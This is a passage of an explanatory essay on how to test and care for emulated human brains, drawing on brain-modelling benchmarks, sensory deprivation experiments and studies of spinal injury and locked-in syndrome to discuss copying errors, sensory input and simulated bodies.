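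Some errors that look random don't fully cancel out. Software that traces neurons through a scan sometimes misses synapses. If it misses 5% of them at random, a neuron's total input will be about 5% too low, because a missed synapse can only reduce the total. Builders who know the miss rate can compensate by scaling up the remaining inputs.

Scaling does not bring back whatever the lost synapses stored. Linssen and Koene note that researchers who mapped the brain of a fruit fly larva found signs that their reconstruction had left out connections. In a person, Linssen and Koene argue, such omissions could erase or distort memories and would look like retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories formed before an injury. Averaging protects quantities that depend on thousands of connections, such as a neuron's overall activity, much better than it protects a memory that depends on a few hundred particular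 synapses. If such a memory were lost, the person might not know it had ever existed.

The same reasoning suggests that an operator should worry most about errors that apply to a whole class of cells, one neuromodulator or a major tract. These errors affect many neurons in the same direction, as a dopamine drug or a tumour does, and those are the disturbances that changed people's conduct. Random tracing errors are likely to leave scattered gaps instead.

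### What researchers check emulations against today

Researchers cannot yet test for most of the errors that matter here, even in small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no standard criteria for evaluating an emulation. The first standardised benchmarks measure how well a model predicts a brain's future activity from its past activity and its wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to also check how an emulation behaves in a body and responds to deliberate perturbations.

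The data for such checks are scarce. The most complete simultaneous recordings from any animal cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*. These recordings last minutes to hours, and most are too slow to catch single nerve impulses. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of known neuromodulatory signals, so a modeller trying to correct that 2% error would often have no measurement to compare the setting with.

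Zanichelli and colleagues also define a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model needs for them to call it an emulation. Its requirements include verified wiring, diverse cell types, neurons divided into compartments, connections that grow and disappear, and several neuromodulator systems that interact through feedback. They rated existing models on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them. They say their report does not address personality preservation, although their scale for a model's outputs has a column for personality that runs from no traits to a complete profile.

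The fruit fly has the best-developed whole-brain models. According to Asimov Press, a group at UC Berkeley built one in 2024 from the fly's wiring map and sent simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons. The resulting firing patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the researchers also checked the model's feeding and grooming responses against real flies. This is a real test because the researchers did not set the path the activity took through the brain. But it covers a couple of simple behaviours in a fly that is not learning, tired or under threat.

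Eon Systems' simulated fly provides less evidence than its lifelike movements suggest, because a well-designed translation from nerve signals to leg movements could produce a convincing walk even from a mediocre brain model. Outside researchers could test this by scrambling the brain model's wiring, leaving the translation unchanged, and seeing whether the fly still walks, but they still have no peer-reviewed account to work from.

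A human emulation would face a similar problem with speech. Most people would find a fluent, friendly conversation the most persuasive evidence that the copy is accurate, but a language component trained on the original's letters could produce one. Operators should therefore not allow such a component between the emulated brain and its voice, or should at least make sure testers can switch it off.

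### An order of tests for a new emulation

An operator should start with tests that cannot harm anyone and give the person responsibility last. Before each step, the operator should save the emulation's state and decide which results would mean stopping. What is owed to a version that fails is a separate question.

1. **Parts of the model.** Builders compare simulated neurons and small patches of tissue with recordings from living tissue. They then halve the timestep and run everything again. As Linssen and Koene explain, too large a timestep makes neurons fire together when they shouldn't, and the false synchrony gradually disappears as the step shrinks. If halving the step changes the result, it was too large.
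2. **The whole brain in deep sleep or under simulated anaesthesia.** Builders check firing rates, the gaps between impulses, and how closely different regions keep time with one another. Runaway activity at this stage would be a seizure in someone who is probably unconscious.
3. **A short waking.** For a few minutes of subjective time, someone the person trusts asks about pain and fear, and whether faces, voices and the person's own body seem right.
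4. **The baseline tests.** Testers give the full battery soon afterwards, including the questions that they kept from the builders. Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive battery as necessary but not sufficient, and EVR is a good reason to agree with them.
5. **Strain.** Testers repeat the conditions that the original went through before the scan, such as the missed night of sleep, and compare how much each of them got worse.
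6. **Ordinary life.** The person spends some months with money to manage, promises to keep, free time and temptations, among people who knew the original. EVR's trouble lay in ordinary life, and the impulse disorders of Parkinson's patients became more common the longer they took the drug, so a clean result in the first week means little.

Linssen and Koene add that running the model for a long time at too low a fidelity might itself damage it, so the operator should repeat the baseline tests after the sixth step.

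A failed test is more useful if it points to a cause. The pairings of failed tests and causes below are hypotheses drawn from the human and modelling evidence, because no one has yet observed a faulty copy of a person.

| Sign | Error to suspect first | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered gaps in old memories, with normal new learning | Missed synapses | Trace a sample of the scan again by another method |
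| Seizures, or widely separated regions firing in step | Too large a timestep | Halve the timestep |
| New gambling, spending, overeating or sexual compulsion | Dopamine settings | Compare several people on the same software, allowing for family history |
| Excellent test scores and a collapsing life | Lower frontal lobes or their connections | Re-examine the scan there and in the tracts leading to the temporal lobes |
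| Normal when rested, disturbed when tired or afraid | Settings that cancel out only at rest | Repeat the strain tests while varying the suspect settings |
| The same odd complaint from unrelated people | A rule that the software applies to everyone | Test that rule against recordings from living tissue |

The person may not report any of this. MDedge quotes a Baltimore neurologist, Howard Weiss, who found that Parkinson's patients tend to deny or play down impulse disorders, so doctors often miss them. Operators should also ask friends and look at how the person has handled money and promises.

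A change in behaviour can also have a cause other than a copying error. Someone who has just lost a body and a former life may overeat, if the virtual body allows it, even if the dopamine settings are correct. If the behaviour stops when builders correct the suspected setting, that is some evidence that the setting caused it, but the person might have recovered anyway. Burns and Swerdlow's case was convincing because the behaviour returned with the tumour. Builders could get equally strong evidence by putting the error back, but that would make someone ill on purpose, so in most cases they should accept the weaker evidence.

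## Supplying sight, sound and touch

An accurate copy of a brain can still go wrong if it gets too little sensory input. A living brain gets a constant stream of sights, sounds and touches, while an emulated brain gets only what its virtual body and surroundings send. A detailed virtual world takes a lot of engineering time and computing power, so builders will be tempted to start with something much simpler, such as text on a blank background. Most of the evidence on how little input is safe comes from experiments in which psychologists paid people to lie still and perceive as little as possible.

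### The McGill experiments

The best-known work on perceptual isolation began in 1951 at McGill University in Montreal. Bexton, Heron and Scott published results in 1954. Their colleague Doane put 13 more male students through nearly the same procedure for *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (1955). Each lay on a comfortable bed in a small cubicle. For 11 of them, the light was always on and a translucent mask blocked out shapes. Cardboard cuffs that extended past the fingertips dulled touch, and the hum of fans covered other sounds. The students earned $20 a day and had agreed to stay for three to six days, but two stayed less than three. *Twilight of the Brain*, a Time magazine report on Heron's volunteers, describes some who lasted six days and others who gave up after one.

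Nine of the 13 students in Doane's study saw things that weren't there, at first only with their eyes closed. The visions began after 30.6 hours on average, with a range of half an hour to 55 hours. They usually started as spots or lines of light and sometimes progressed to wallpaper-like patterns, objects or whole scenes. The students had little control over them. One tried to see a bottle of beer at the experimenter's suggestion, but saw an empty bottle upside down. Of 29 earlier McGill volunteers, 18 hallucinated at times they could identify, four were confident that they had not hallucinated, and seven couldn't say when it had happened or whether they had been awake.

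The visions stopped as soon as ordinary sight returned, but for another 15 or 20 minutes flat floors seemed to curve, and 12 of the 13 subjects saw the room shimmer or drift. Heron (1957), in *The pathology of boredom*, also reported impaired thinking, childish emotional reactions and changes in brain waves.

### How much came from expectation

When Doane's volunteers entered the cubicle, the experimenter told them to report any "visual images" that appeared, a fairly strong hint that they might see some. Orne and Scheibe (1964) tested the effect of such hints without any sensory deprivation. They left 20 male students, one at a time, in a well-lit room for four hours with a desk, comfortable chairs, a sandwich and a pile of optional arithmetic. The students could walk about and hear birds outside.

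Ten of the students met an experimenter who wore a white coat, asked about dizziness and fainting, and kept a tray labelled "Emergency Tray" in view. They signed a form releasing the hospital from legal responsibility, and the experimenter showed them a red alarm button that would get them out. The other ten met an experimenter in business clothes, who told them that they were a control group and could knock on the window to leave. The first group did worse than the controls on 13 of 14 measures, and six of these differences were large enough to meet the researchers' lenient 10% standard. The first group also reported more symptoms, such as wavering walls and objects moving on the desk, and one of them pressed the button.

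Orne and Scheibe noted that their experiment gave no evidence about the effects of real sensory restriction. Most of the symptoms were mild, but Orne and Scheibe believed that the students felt real discomfort and were not simply playing along. Emulated people will have signed much more worrying forms before waking than the students did, so some may develop symptoms even when sight, sound and touch are well supplied.

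A larger experiment for the US Army gives a better idea of how well the McGill result holds up. *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (Myers, Murphy and colleagues, 1966) describes how 176 of 401 willing soldiers were chosen at random to spend four days alone in dark, soundproofed rooms, while another 176 volunteers led nearly normal lives nearby. More than a third of the isolated men asked to leave early. As a group, the isolated men did worse than the controls on complex mental tasks but better on simple ones. They also lost track of time and grew more restless by the day, and some believed that someone was hiding in the room.

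However, control soldiers who spent only a brief period in the dark reported visions as often and as vividly as the men isolated in the dark for four days. Seeing things in the dark is apparently normal, although the isolated men sometimes found their visions uncontrollable and frightening. The restlessness and poorer thinking are harder to dismiss, because assignment to the rooms was random. Expectation could still have contributed, since everyone knew which group he was in, and the isolated men also had no company and lived mainly on a canned liquid diet.

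### Darkness and fog

The McGill mask let in plenty of light but no pattern, which seems to be worse than darkness. Doane kept two of his 13 volunteers in total darkness until near the end of their stay, and both reported hallucinations almost as soon as a translucent mask replaced the opaque one. He also darkened the room for five men who were already hallucinating in diffuse light. Their visions became more vivid for a few minutes, but within two hours had disappeared in three men and greatly diminished in the other two. The samples are tiny, but expectation is a poor explanation for these results, because few people would guess that darkness first strengthens visions and then weakens them.

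Another four volunteers wore the translucent mask while they walked, talked and listened to the radio. Two of them hallucinated, one for the first time during a walk outdoors. Company and plenty of sound evidently didn't make up for being unable to see shapes. *Time Perception and the Experience of Time* describes how psychologists still produce such uniform visual fields, often by covering the eyes with halved ping-pong balls under red light.

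Samson (1966) offers two possible reasons why darkness and diffuse light act differently: people are more used to darkness, and receptors in the eye may fire more by themselves in the dark. If the second reason is right, an emulated brain without simulated eyes is worse off than a person in a dark room, because it gets no signal at all. It is closer to someone with a severed optic nerve. *Neurophenomenology of induced and natural synaesthesia* cites nine patients with optic nerve damage in whom sounds set off flashes or patterns within as little as one to three days of losing vision. A builder could avoid this by simulating the eye's background activity even when the scene is black.

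### Blindfolds, dark rooms and failing sight

Merabet, Maguire and colleagues (2004), in *Visual Hallucinations During Prolonged Blindfolding in Sighted Subjects*, blindfolded 13 healthy adults for five days. Ten hallucinated, usually starting on the first or second day, and none of 18 people without blindfolds did. The researchers gave the blindfolded participants voice recorders for their thoughts, but did not explain what the recordings were for or prompt anyone to describe visions. This makes expectation a less likely explanation than in the McGill work, although participants might have guessed the researchers' interest from the blindfolding itself.

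The visions often matched the situation. One woman saw a green face while standing in front of what she knew was a mirror, and another saw her arms leave a trail of light as she moved them. The participants knew that none of it was real, but one man had difficulty walking because he seemed to see obstacles. Seven of the 13 spent eight hours a day on Braille and other touch activities, and they were about as likely to hallucinate as the other six. Nobody reported a vision during the touch training, perhaps because they were concentrating or their hands were busy.

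Mind Hacks' *Hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009) describes an experiment by Mason and Brady in which volunteers reported more hallucinations, paranoid thoughts and low mood after just 15 minutes in a dark, silent room. But the researchers had provided a panic button, the same cue that Orne and Scheibe had used. *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation* describes a better comparison, in which the same people also spent time in ordinary seclusion. Their scores on a questionnaire about psychosis-like experiences rose during deprivation but not during seclusion. In *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation*, a tendency to hallucinate in everyday life was the strongest predictor of these experiences. Anxiety also predicted them, but suggestibility didn't. The baseline should therefore include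 a questionnaire on everyday hallucinations, so that the operator knows who needs the richest sensory input at the start.

People who are losing their sight can have complex hallucinations while their thinking remains clear, a condition called Charles Bonnet syndrome. *The Charles Bonnet syndrome* (1991) analysed 64 published cases, in which episodes lasted from a few seconds to most of a day and recurred over days to years. Published cases can't show how common the condition is, and many blind people never hallucinate. Merabet and colleagues note that nobody has reported visual hallucinations in people blind from birth. An emulation of someone born blind probably needs no sight, since its input should match what the original's brain grew up with.

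### Why a brain without input sees things

On one widely held account, the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and corrects the prediction when the signals arrive. The simplest version treats what a person perceives as a weighted average:

P = (aE + bS) / (a + b)

The brain combines what it expects with what the senses report, weighting each by how reliable it takes it to be. If it treats the senses as nine times as reliable as its expectations, they determine 90% of what the person perceives. If fog or blindness makes it treat the senses as very unreliable, the person perceives roughly what the brain expected.

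The formula doesn't explain the green face by itself, because someone wearing a blindfold should expect to see nothing. A second step is probably needed. Doane proposed that nerve cells cut off from their usual input become oversensitive, as muscles do when they lose their nerve supply. *Short-term visual deprivation reduces interference effects of task-irrelevant facial expressions* cites an experiment in which 45 minutes without light made it easier to trigger illusory flashes by magnetically stimulating the visual cortex. The change lasted two hours after the light returned. An oversensitive cortex could mistake its own random activity for a signal. Merabet and colleagues suggest that other brain areas then organise this activity into something that fits the context, such as a face in a mirror, though they say the mechanism is still debated.

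An emulated person would hallucinate on the same timetable as a human only if the model includes this adjustment of sensitivity. Too strong an adjustment might cause seizures in a dark room, while a model without any might produce no hallucinations at all. In that case, their absence would be evidence of a missing mechanism rather than a robust mind.

### When little input is pleasant

Some people pay for sensory deprivation in the form of flotation sessions, in which they lie in warm salt water in a dark, quiet tank, typically for about an hour. Peter Suedfeld and, more recently, Justin Feinstein and colleagues have reported benefits from such sessions. Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill (1991) wrote in *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues* that people by then widely regarded restricted stimulation as beneficial, and thought this a good reason to re-examine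 Orne and Scheibe's finding.

The benefits don't contradict the McGill results, because floaters choose to be there, expect to enjoy it and know it will soon end. They also still feel their breathing and heartbeat, which a virtual body may lack. An emulated person could safely have an hour of quiet and darkness if they asked for it, but flotation research doesn't support making either the default.

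### What the virtual world should supply

The structure of light and sound seems to matter more than their quantity. An ordinary room with a table, a window and some street noise should be better for the person than a bright, empty void. If the software that draws the world fails, the operator should pause the emulation rather than leave the person in a grey fog, since no subjective time passes during a pause.

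Repeating the same recorded day would probably not give an emulated person enough variety. *A phenomenology of meditation-induced light experiences* explains that people get used to monotonous input and filter it out, so it can come to resemble having no input. Orne and Scheibe's control students typically sat contentedly for four hours in a plain room with some arithmetic to do, but nobody knows how many weeks a person could tolerate there.

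Random noise won't provide the right kind of unpredictability. White noise is unpredictable from one instant to the next but extremely monotonous. The isolated soldiers wanted meaningful sound more than the controls did, and meaningless noise annoyed them more. Events with causes, such as weather, live news or a neighbour with their own habits, would be better because the person could partly predict them.

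**Response to movement.** A detailed virtual world can still fail to respond to what the person does. None of these experiments tested that directly, but some results suggest it would be harmful. After days without seeing shapes, eight of Doane's 13 volunteers found that objects seemed to shift when they moved their head, eyes or body. Doane also cites Ivo Kohler's work with distorting lenses, which suggests that the brain's learned rules for keeping the visible world stable break down if vision stays altered for long enough. If turning the head by 30 degrees shifts the virtual scene by 33, the person may adapt and stop complaining, but they would then have trouble when they moved to a world with the correct geometry.

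Doane measured such changes without relying on complaints by asking six people to line up hanging strings until the strings seemed to form a straight row. After wearing the mask, five of the six saw flat surfaces as curved, and their rows were off in the direction this would predict. The original person could do the same task before the scan, and the emulated person could repeat it in the virtual world.

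### Starting up in the dark

An emulated person whose only world was text would still have to receive it through some sense, most likely as letters on an otherwise uniform visual field. The text would give the person something to think about but might not prevent hallucinations. Two of Doane's four mask-only volunteers hallucinated even though they had conversation and the radio. The third column shows how long the same periods would last outside if the emulation ran at 1,000 times normal speed.

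| Time without ordinary input | What happened to biological people | Outside time at 1,000× |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes without sight | Sounds set off flashes or patterns in 57%, according to *Neurophenomenology of induced and natural synaesthesia* | 0.3 seconds |
| 15 minutes of darkness and silence | More hallucinations, paranoid thoughts and low mood | 0.9 seconds |
| 45 minutes without light | Visual cortex easier to excite | 2.7 seconds |
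| 30.6 hours, mostly in uniform light | Average first hallucination among the nine of Doane's students who had any | 1 minute 50 seconds |
| 4 days of darkness and quiet | More than a third of soldiers had asked to leave | 5 minutes 46 seconds |

An emulated person can probably tolerate a few minutes of very little sensory input at normal speed if a familiar voice explains what is happening. Leaving them in that state at high speed while the staff finish building the virtual world would not be tolerable, because they would experience a much longer wait.

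The earliest signs are likely to be flashes that accompany sounds, and spots or lines that appear when the person closes their eyes. Restlessness is easy to measure, and high restlessness in the soldiers tended to precede a request to leave. The person may also lose track of time, be unsure whether they have slept, or ask for something to listen to, however dull. Staff should begin with open questions, because reading out a list of hallucinations might induce them. For the same reason, the exit should look like an ordinary door, not an emergency button.

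Easy agreement is another warning sign. Myers and colleagues found that isolation made soldiers more susceptible to influence, and that simple propaganda swayed the less intelligent among them. An operator should not ask for consent to anything important from a person who has just spent hours in a world with little to see, hear or touch.

Few sensory deprivation experiments lasted more than a week. John Zubek's laboratory in Manitoba kept some of its more than 500 volunteers in darkness and silence for up to two weeks, according to Canada's History. *Graphical illustration and functional neuroimaging of visual hallucinations during prolonged blindfolding* (Sireteanu, Oertel and colleagues, 2008) describes a healthy woman who hallucinated while blindfolded for three weeks. An emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed would experience two weeks in about 20 minutes.

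Experimental volunteers could also leave. The soldiers who left had found isolation more stressful than those who stayed did, so results from people who completed the four days probably understate the harm to someone who has no way out. Biological volunteers are unlikely to provide better figures. Isolation research declined sharply from the mid-1970s, perhaps partly because the public learned how much of it the military had funded, according to *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments*.

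## Supplying a body

The isolated volunteers at McGill still breathed, got hungry and could feel their hearts beat, but an emulated person might not. Interoception, the brain's sensing of the body's internal state, depends on signals from the heart, lungs, gut and blood. Builders may leave these signals out because a face on a screen looks the same without them. Psychologists have argued since the 1880s about whether someone without these signals would still feel fear or want anything.

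### What theories of emotion predict

According to *Understanding Emotions*, William James proposed in 1884 that perceiving something exciting directly causes bodily changes, and that our feeling of those changes is the emotion. In his account, a person who meets a bear trembles first, and fear is the feeling of trembling. Carl Lange proposed something similar a year later, so psychologists call the idea the James-Lange theory. Walter Cannon objected in the 1920s that removing a cat's entire sympathetic nervous system, which speeds up the heart in an emergency, did not change its emotional behaviour.

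Antonio Damasio, who helped describe the patient EVR, later extended the idea to decisions. In his somatic marker hypothesis, an option that resembles a past disaster sets off a bodily reaction, such as a tightening stomach, which marks the option as bad before the person reasons about it. He thought patients like EVR chose badly because their damaged frontal lobes no longer set off these reactions. He also allowed for a shortcut in which brain areas that represent the body act as if the reaction had happened.

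If James was right, an emulated person without a body could judge that something was dangerous but would not feel afraid. If Cannon was right, the person's emotions would be roughly normal. Damasio's prediction is less definite, because the outcome depends on whether the shortcut keeps working when no real body corrects it. If the shortcut slowly went wrong, the person could pass every early test and months later start making decisions like EVR's.

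### Spinal injury

A complete spinal cord injury cuts off most signals from below it, so people injured high in the cord provide the closest test of James's theory. In *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, Hohmann (1966) interviewed 25 male veterans, five at each of five levels of injury, a median of 11 years after injury. He asked them to recall an emotional event from before the injury and a comparable one since. Most reported weaker fear, anger and sexual excitement, and the loss tended to be greater the higher the injury. All five men with neck injuries felt less fear, four of them much less. One said of a difficult exam, "I don't really feel afraid, not all tense and shaky". The men also wept more easily at films, farewells and church services.

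Hohmann was paraplegic himself, which helped the men speak openly. Some of them had told an earlier interviewer that little had changed, and explained that they hadn't wanted that interviewer to think them odd. But Hohmann's own injury also led him to expect weaker feelings, and he scored the answers himself. He also had no uninjured comparison group, and the men, whose median age was 36, might well have become calmer since their twenties even without an injury.

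Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991), in *Spinal cord lesions, peripheral feedback, and intensities of emotional feelings*, repeated the study with 37 patients and a stricter method. They scored each remembered emotion with a questionnaire that separated bodily feelings, such as shaking hands, from mental ones, such as a sense of having no control. Among the 23 patients who could remember two comparable frights, the average score for mental fear rose from 10.8 before the injury to 13.1 after it. Scores for mental anger did not change reliably. When the patients rated their own emotions on 20 scales, the averages on 18 had moved towards stronger, quicker, longer or more frequent emotion.

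That is strong evidence against a general loss of feeling, although not as strong as 18 out of 20 sounds, because the same people filled in all the scales. The patients' average score for bodily fear was also 7.6 both before and after. If they still felt their fear in the body, the study could not show what happens when bodily feeling disappears. Patients with higher injuries did report less bodily fear without a matching drop in mental fear, which is the study's strongest evidence against James. The patients may also have been guarded with interviewers who, unlike Hohmann, did not have spinal cord injuries themselves.

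Other researchers have mostly found less loss of emotion than Hohmann did. Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher (1988), in *Autonomic Arousal Feedback and Emotional Experience*, found that people with spinal injuries still reported intense emotions. Pilar Cobos and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2002 after showing emotional pictures to injured and uninjured people. Pistoia and colleagues found a narrower problem. People with complete injuries recognised emotional faces normally but had difficulty judging their own emotion towards frightening and angry scenes, according to the summary by Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016) in *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*.

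Damasio's hypothesis has not fared much better than James's. Researchers often test it with a gambling task, in which people learn from wins and losses to avoid decks of cards that pay well but lose money overall. Patients with brain damage like EVR's tend to keep choosing those decks. In 2001 the psychologists North and O'Carroll found that people with spinal cord injuries at the neck did about as well on the task as uninjured people. Hugo Critchley and colleagues studied patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease that destroys the nerves through which the brain speeds up the heart and makes the skin sweat. The patients' bodies barely reacted to stress, but they had at most subtle impairments in emotional feeling and in their performance on social and emotional tasks.

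### Locked-in syndrome

A stroke or injury in the brainstem can cause locked-in syndrome, in which a person is conscious but cannot speak or move anything except the eyes. Many patients communicate by blinking. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 168 members of the French association for the syndrome, and 91 replied. The NESS's *Locked-In and Happy* (2011) reports that 47 of these were happy and 18 unhappy, which leaves 26 unclassified. The usual headline figure of 72% happy excludes those 26. The 47 happy people were 52% of those who replied and 28% of those who received the questionnaire.

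The people who answered were probably better off than most. Medical Xpress' *'Locked-in' patients happier than thought* (2011) reports that two-thirds had a partner and lived at home, and that 70% were religious. The survey missed patients who had died, who had never joined the association or who had nobody to help them answer. It also missed anyone who had lost even their eye movements, the group most relevant to an emulated person with no way to act.

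The wording of the questions also mattered. Patients rated their lives on a scale from −5, the worst period before the illness, to +5, the best, according to HealthDay's *Majority of Locked-In Syndrome Patients Happy*. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships, but only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important. Only 7% wanted euthanasia, but 58% would not have wanted doctors to resuscitate them after a cardiac arrest. In *A European survey on attitudes towards pain and end-of-life issues*, a similar share, 56% of 3,332 conference attendees, said they would not want to be kept alive with locked-in syndrome.

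Well-being seems to last among locked-in patients who can be followed over time. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, questioned 39 patients in 2007 and again in 2013. Nearly 75% reported a stable or better quality of life, and their degree of disability at the start did not predict their quality of life at the end.

### Why the patients are a best case

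All of these patients kept far more of a body than an emulated brain would have by default:

| Condition | Signals from heart, lungs and gut | Feeling in skin and limbs | Hormones and blood chemistry | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete spinal injury at the neck | Those that travel by the vagus nerve | Mainly head and neck | Present | Mainly head and neck |
| Pure autonomic failure | Present, but the organs react weakly | Normal | Present, with weak stress reactions | Normal |
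| Locked-in syndrome | Mostly normal | Mostly normal | Present | Eyes |
| Emulated brain with no body | None | None | Only values that the software supplies | None |

The vagus nerve runs from the brainstem to the heart, lungs and gut without passing through the spinal cord, so a person who can't feel their legs may still feel sick with fear. Spinal patients also still breathe, with a ventilator if necessary, and breathing may matter in its own right. In experiments on mice, *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation* links a brain rhythm that follows the breath to how long a frightened animal stays frozen, though not to whether it freezes.

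The patients had also lived in an ordinary body for decades before they lost part of it. An emulated person would have the same kind of experience to draw on, at least at first, because the scan would preserve what the brain had learned. Nobody knows how long such learning lasts without any signals to maintain it.

An emulated brain also needs simulated blood chemistry. The brainstem measures carbon dioxide to control breathing, and a high level makes people feel that they are suffocating. The builder has to choose a carbon dioxide level for the model, and the wrong one could make the person wake up in a panic that reassurance won't stop.

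### Wanting things without bodily needs

A person can have normal feelings and still lack any reason to get up. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a mathematical account of how bodily needs produce motivation. They describe the body by a list of quantities, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with a set point that the body tries to maintain. Drive is the overall distance from those set points:

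D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of quantity i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m control how steeply drive grows. The reward from an outcome that changes the body by K is the amount by which it reduces drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With n = 4 and m = 2, drive for a single quantity is the square of its distance from the set point. If someone is 10 units short of energy, a snack that provides 5 units cuts drive from 100 to 25, for a reward of 75. If they are only 5 units short, the same snack gives a reward of 25. If they have just eaten and are at the set point, it takes them 5 units past it, for a reward of −25.

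If the virtual body stayed at its set points whatever the person did, drive would always be 0, and so would the reward. Dinner, a warm room after a cold walk and rest after hard work would no longer matter as relief from a need.

A body with one variable stuck at the wrong value would be worse. Suppose the person is 5 units short of energy and a software fault holds their temperature 10 units too low. Drive is √(5⁴ + 10⁴), or about 103, and a perfect meal reduces it only to 100, so the meal's reward is about 3 instead of the 25 it would be at normal temperature. One faulty setting could dull every other bodily pleasure, and a clinician might well diagnose depression.

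The operator couldn't solve the problem of hunger by resetting it to zero every few hours. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for the same amount of water sent straight to the stomach. They suggest that animals estimate what a drink will do for them from its taste and feel. A virtual meal would need flavour, followed by the effect on the body that the flavour led the person to expect.

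Loss of motivation might also spread slowly. In this model, things such as money become rewarding because they lead to something that reduces drive. If they no longer lead to it, their learned value should fade, but only with experience. An emulated person could work hard out of habit in the first month and lose interest by the sixth.

Keramati and Gutkin tested their model against animal behaviour, mostly by simulation, and they say it applies only to rewards tied to a bodily regulatory system. Extending it to social rewards and novelty remains, in their words, "a key challenge for the future". The model therefore doesn't cover curiosity, attachment to other people or the wish for status. An emulated mathematician might lose all interest in food and still love her children and her work. The locked-in patients' satisfaction with their relationships is some encouragement, although they still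 had bodily needs.

Even those motives may depend on the body indirectly, because hormones act on the dopamine neurons that help the brain learn what is worth pursuing. Insulin and leptin, which signal ample energy, reduce the activity of these neurons, and ghrelin, which signals hunger, increases it. If a builder fixed all three at the levels of someone permanently well fed, all three would lower dopamine activity. This could cause a neuromodulator error opposite to those that made some Parkinson's patients gamble.

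### Choosing a body

An operator could give the emulated person no body, a simple one that senses and responds to the virtual world, a full simulation of the original person's physiology, or a body designed to differ from the original.

Running an emulation with **no body** is the least demanding option and may be acceptable for a very short test. According to Shores's *Nick Bostrom & Anders Sandberg* (2009), Sandberg and Bostrom also thought that early emulations could do without full bodily capacities but long-term ones could not. No human evidence supports leaving a person without a body for long.

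**A simple feedback loop** has a better case. Zanichelli and colleagues set out the argument that long-term memories and personality are in the brain, while the body mostly contributes passing states such as moods. People lose limbs and organs, and some have their cochleas replaced, yet they remain the same people. The brain's orderly maps of the skin and muscles also give builders places to connect a substitute. The argument fails for a model whose connections can't change, because the emulated brain has to adapt. It also relies on people who lost one part and kept the rest, and their cases don't show that a person could do without every part at once.

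**Full simulated physiology** avoids that gamble. Zanichelli and colleagues note that learned movements fit the length, weight and muscles of a person's own limbs, and that some of this learning takes place in the spinal cord, which a scan of the brain alone would miss. Hormones and metabolism also affect temperament and drives. But a detailed body adds more possible software errors that could make someone ill. A badly simulated thyroid, for example, could cause misery. Existing tools cover only part of the job. OpenSim models muscles and bones, and MuJoCo models movement and contact, but neither was built to simulate hunger.

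**An altered body** may be what the person most wants. Someone scanned at 80 with arthritis is unlikely to want an exact copy of their joints, and someone paralysed may hope to walk. But a person's old skills may not suit the new body. It would be sensible to start with familiar proportions and make one change at a time, so that if the person becomes distressed the operator knows which change to reverse.

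For a first human emulation, the evidence favours a simulated body that is more detailed than a simple loop but short of full physiology. The person should have a heartbeat and breath that respond to effort and fear, a stomach that empties, and hormones that rise and fall through the day. Technicians could record these rhythms in the original person for a few weeks before the scan, at rest and under stress. The simulation would need to supply the signals the brain expects from a working liver, but not simulate the liver itself.

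### Switching off hunger, pain and fatigue

The strongest case is for limiting pain. Pain protects living people from injury, but a virtual body can't be injured in a way that matters unless the software makes it so. The operator should limit the virtual body's pain signals rather than alter the brain's response to them, because altering the brain changes the person and may be harder to undo.

Removing bodily distress altogether might affect how the person responds to distress in others. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (Guadagni et al., 2019) reports that people with spinal injuries tended to work out what others felt by reasoning rather than by sharing the feeling. This is only a hint, because those people had lost much more than pain, and many spinal patients have chronic pain. Such an effect would matter most for someone whose job involves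 decisions about other people's suffering.

The pleasure of eating depends on the discomfort of the hunger before it. With the same n and m as above, a full meal is worth 81 to someone 9 units short and 9 to someone 3 units short, so cutting hunger to a third would cut this part of the pleasure to a ninth. Keramati and Gutkin leave n and m as free parameters, so the true ratio could be quite different, but an operator should expect milder hunger to make meals less enjoyable. Some people would accept that trade, but they should be able to adjust the setting themselves in case they change their minds.

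Simulated muscles don't have to tire, though some people would miss the feeling of having earned a rest. The need for sleep arises in the brain, so changing the virtual body won't remove it.

### How a poor body would show

Outward behaviour is a weak guide to what a person feels. Some of Hohmann's patients regularly displayed emotions they didn't feel, because otherwise people wouldn't take them seriously. An emulated person who wants to seem well has the same reason to pretend.

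It is better to ask an emulated person where in the body they felt their last fright, and to compare the answer with the original person's. Bermond and colleagues' method suits this because it scores the bodily and mental sides of emotion separately. If the bodily score collapses while the mental score holds steady, the virtual body probably has a fault. The same fault may be present if someone feels unreal or watches themselves act as if from outside. Easy weeping is a less useful sign, because grief could equally cause it.

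Motivation can be measured directly. Hungry rats press a lever more times for food than well-fed rats do. Before the scan, the original could do a dull task for snacks, once after breakfast and once after missing lunch, and the emulated person could repeat both sessions. If the emulated person works equally hard in both, hunger isn't reaching the part of the brain that decides what is worth the effort. Repeating the task every subjective month, with money and an interesting puzzle as rewards alongside food, would show whether a loss of motivation was spreading beyond food. The gambling task is worth repeating too, because the failure suggested by Damasio's hypothesis might take time to appear.

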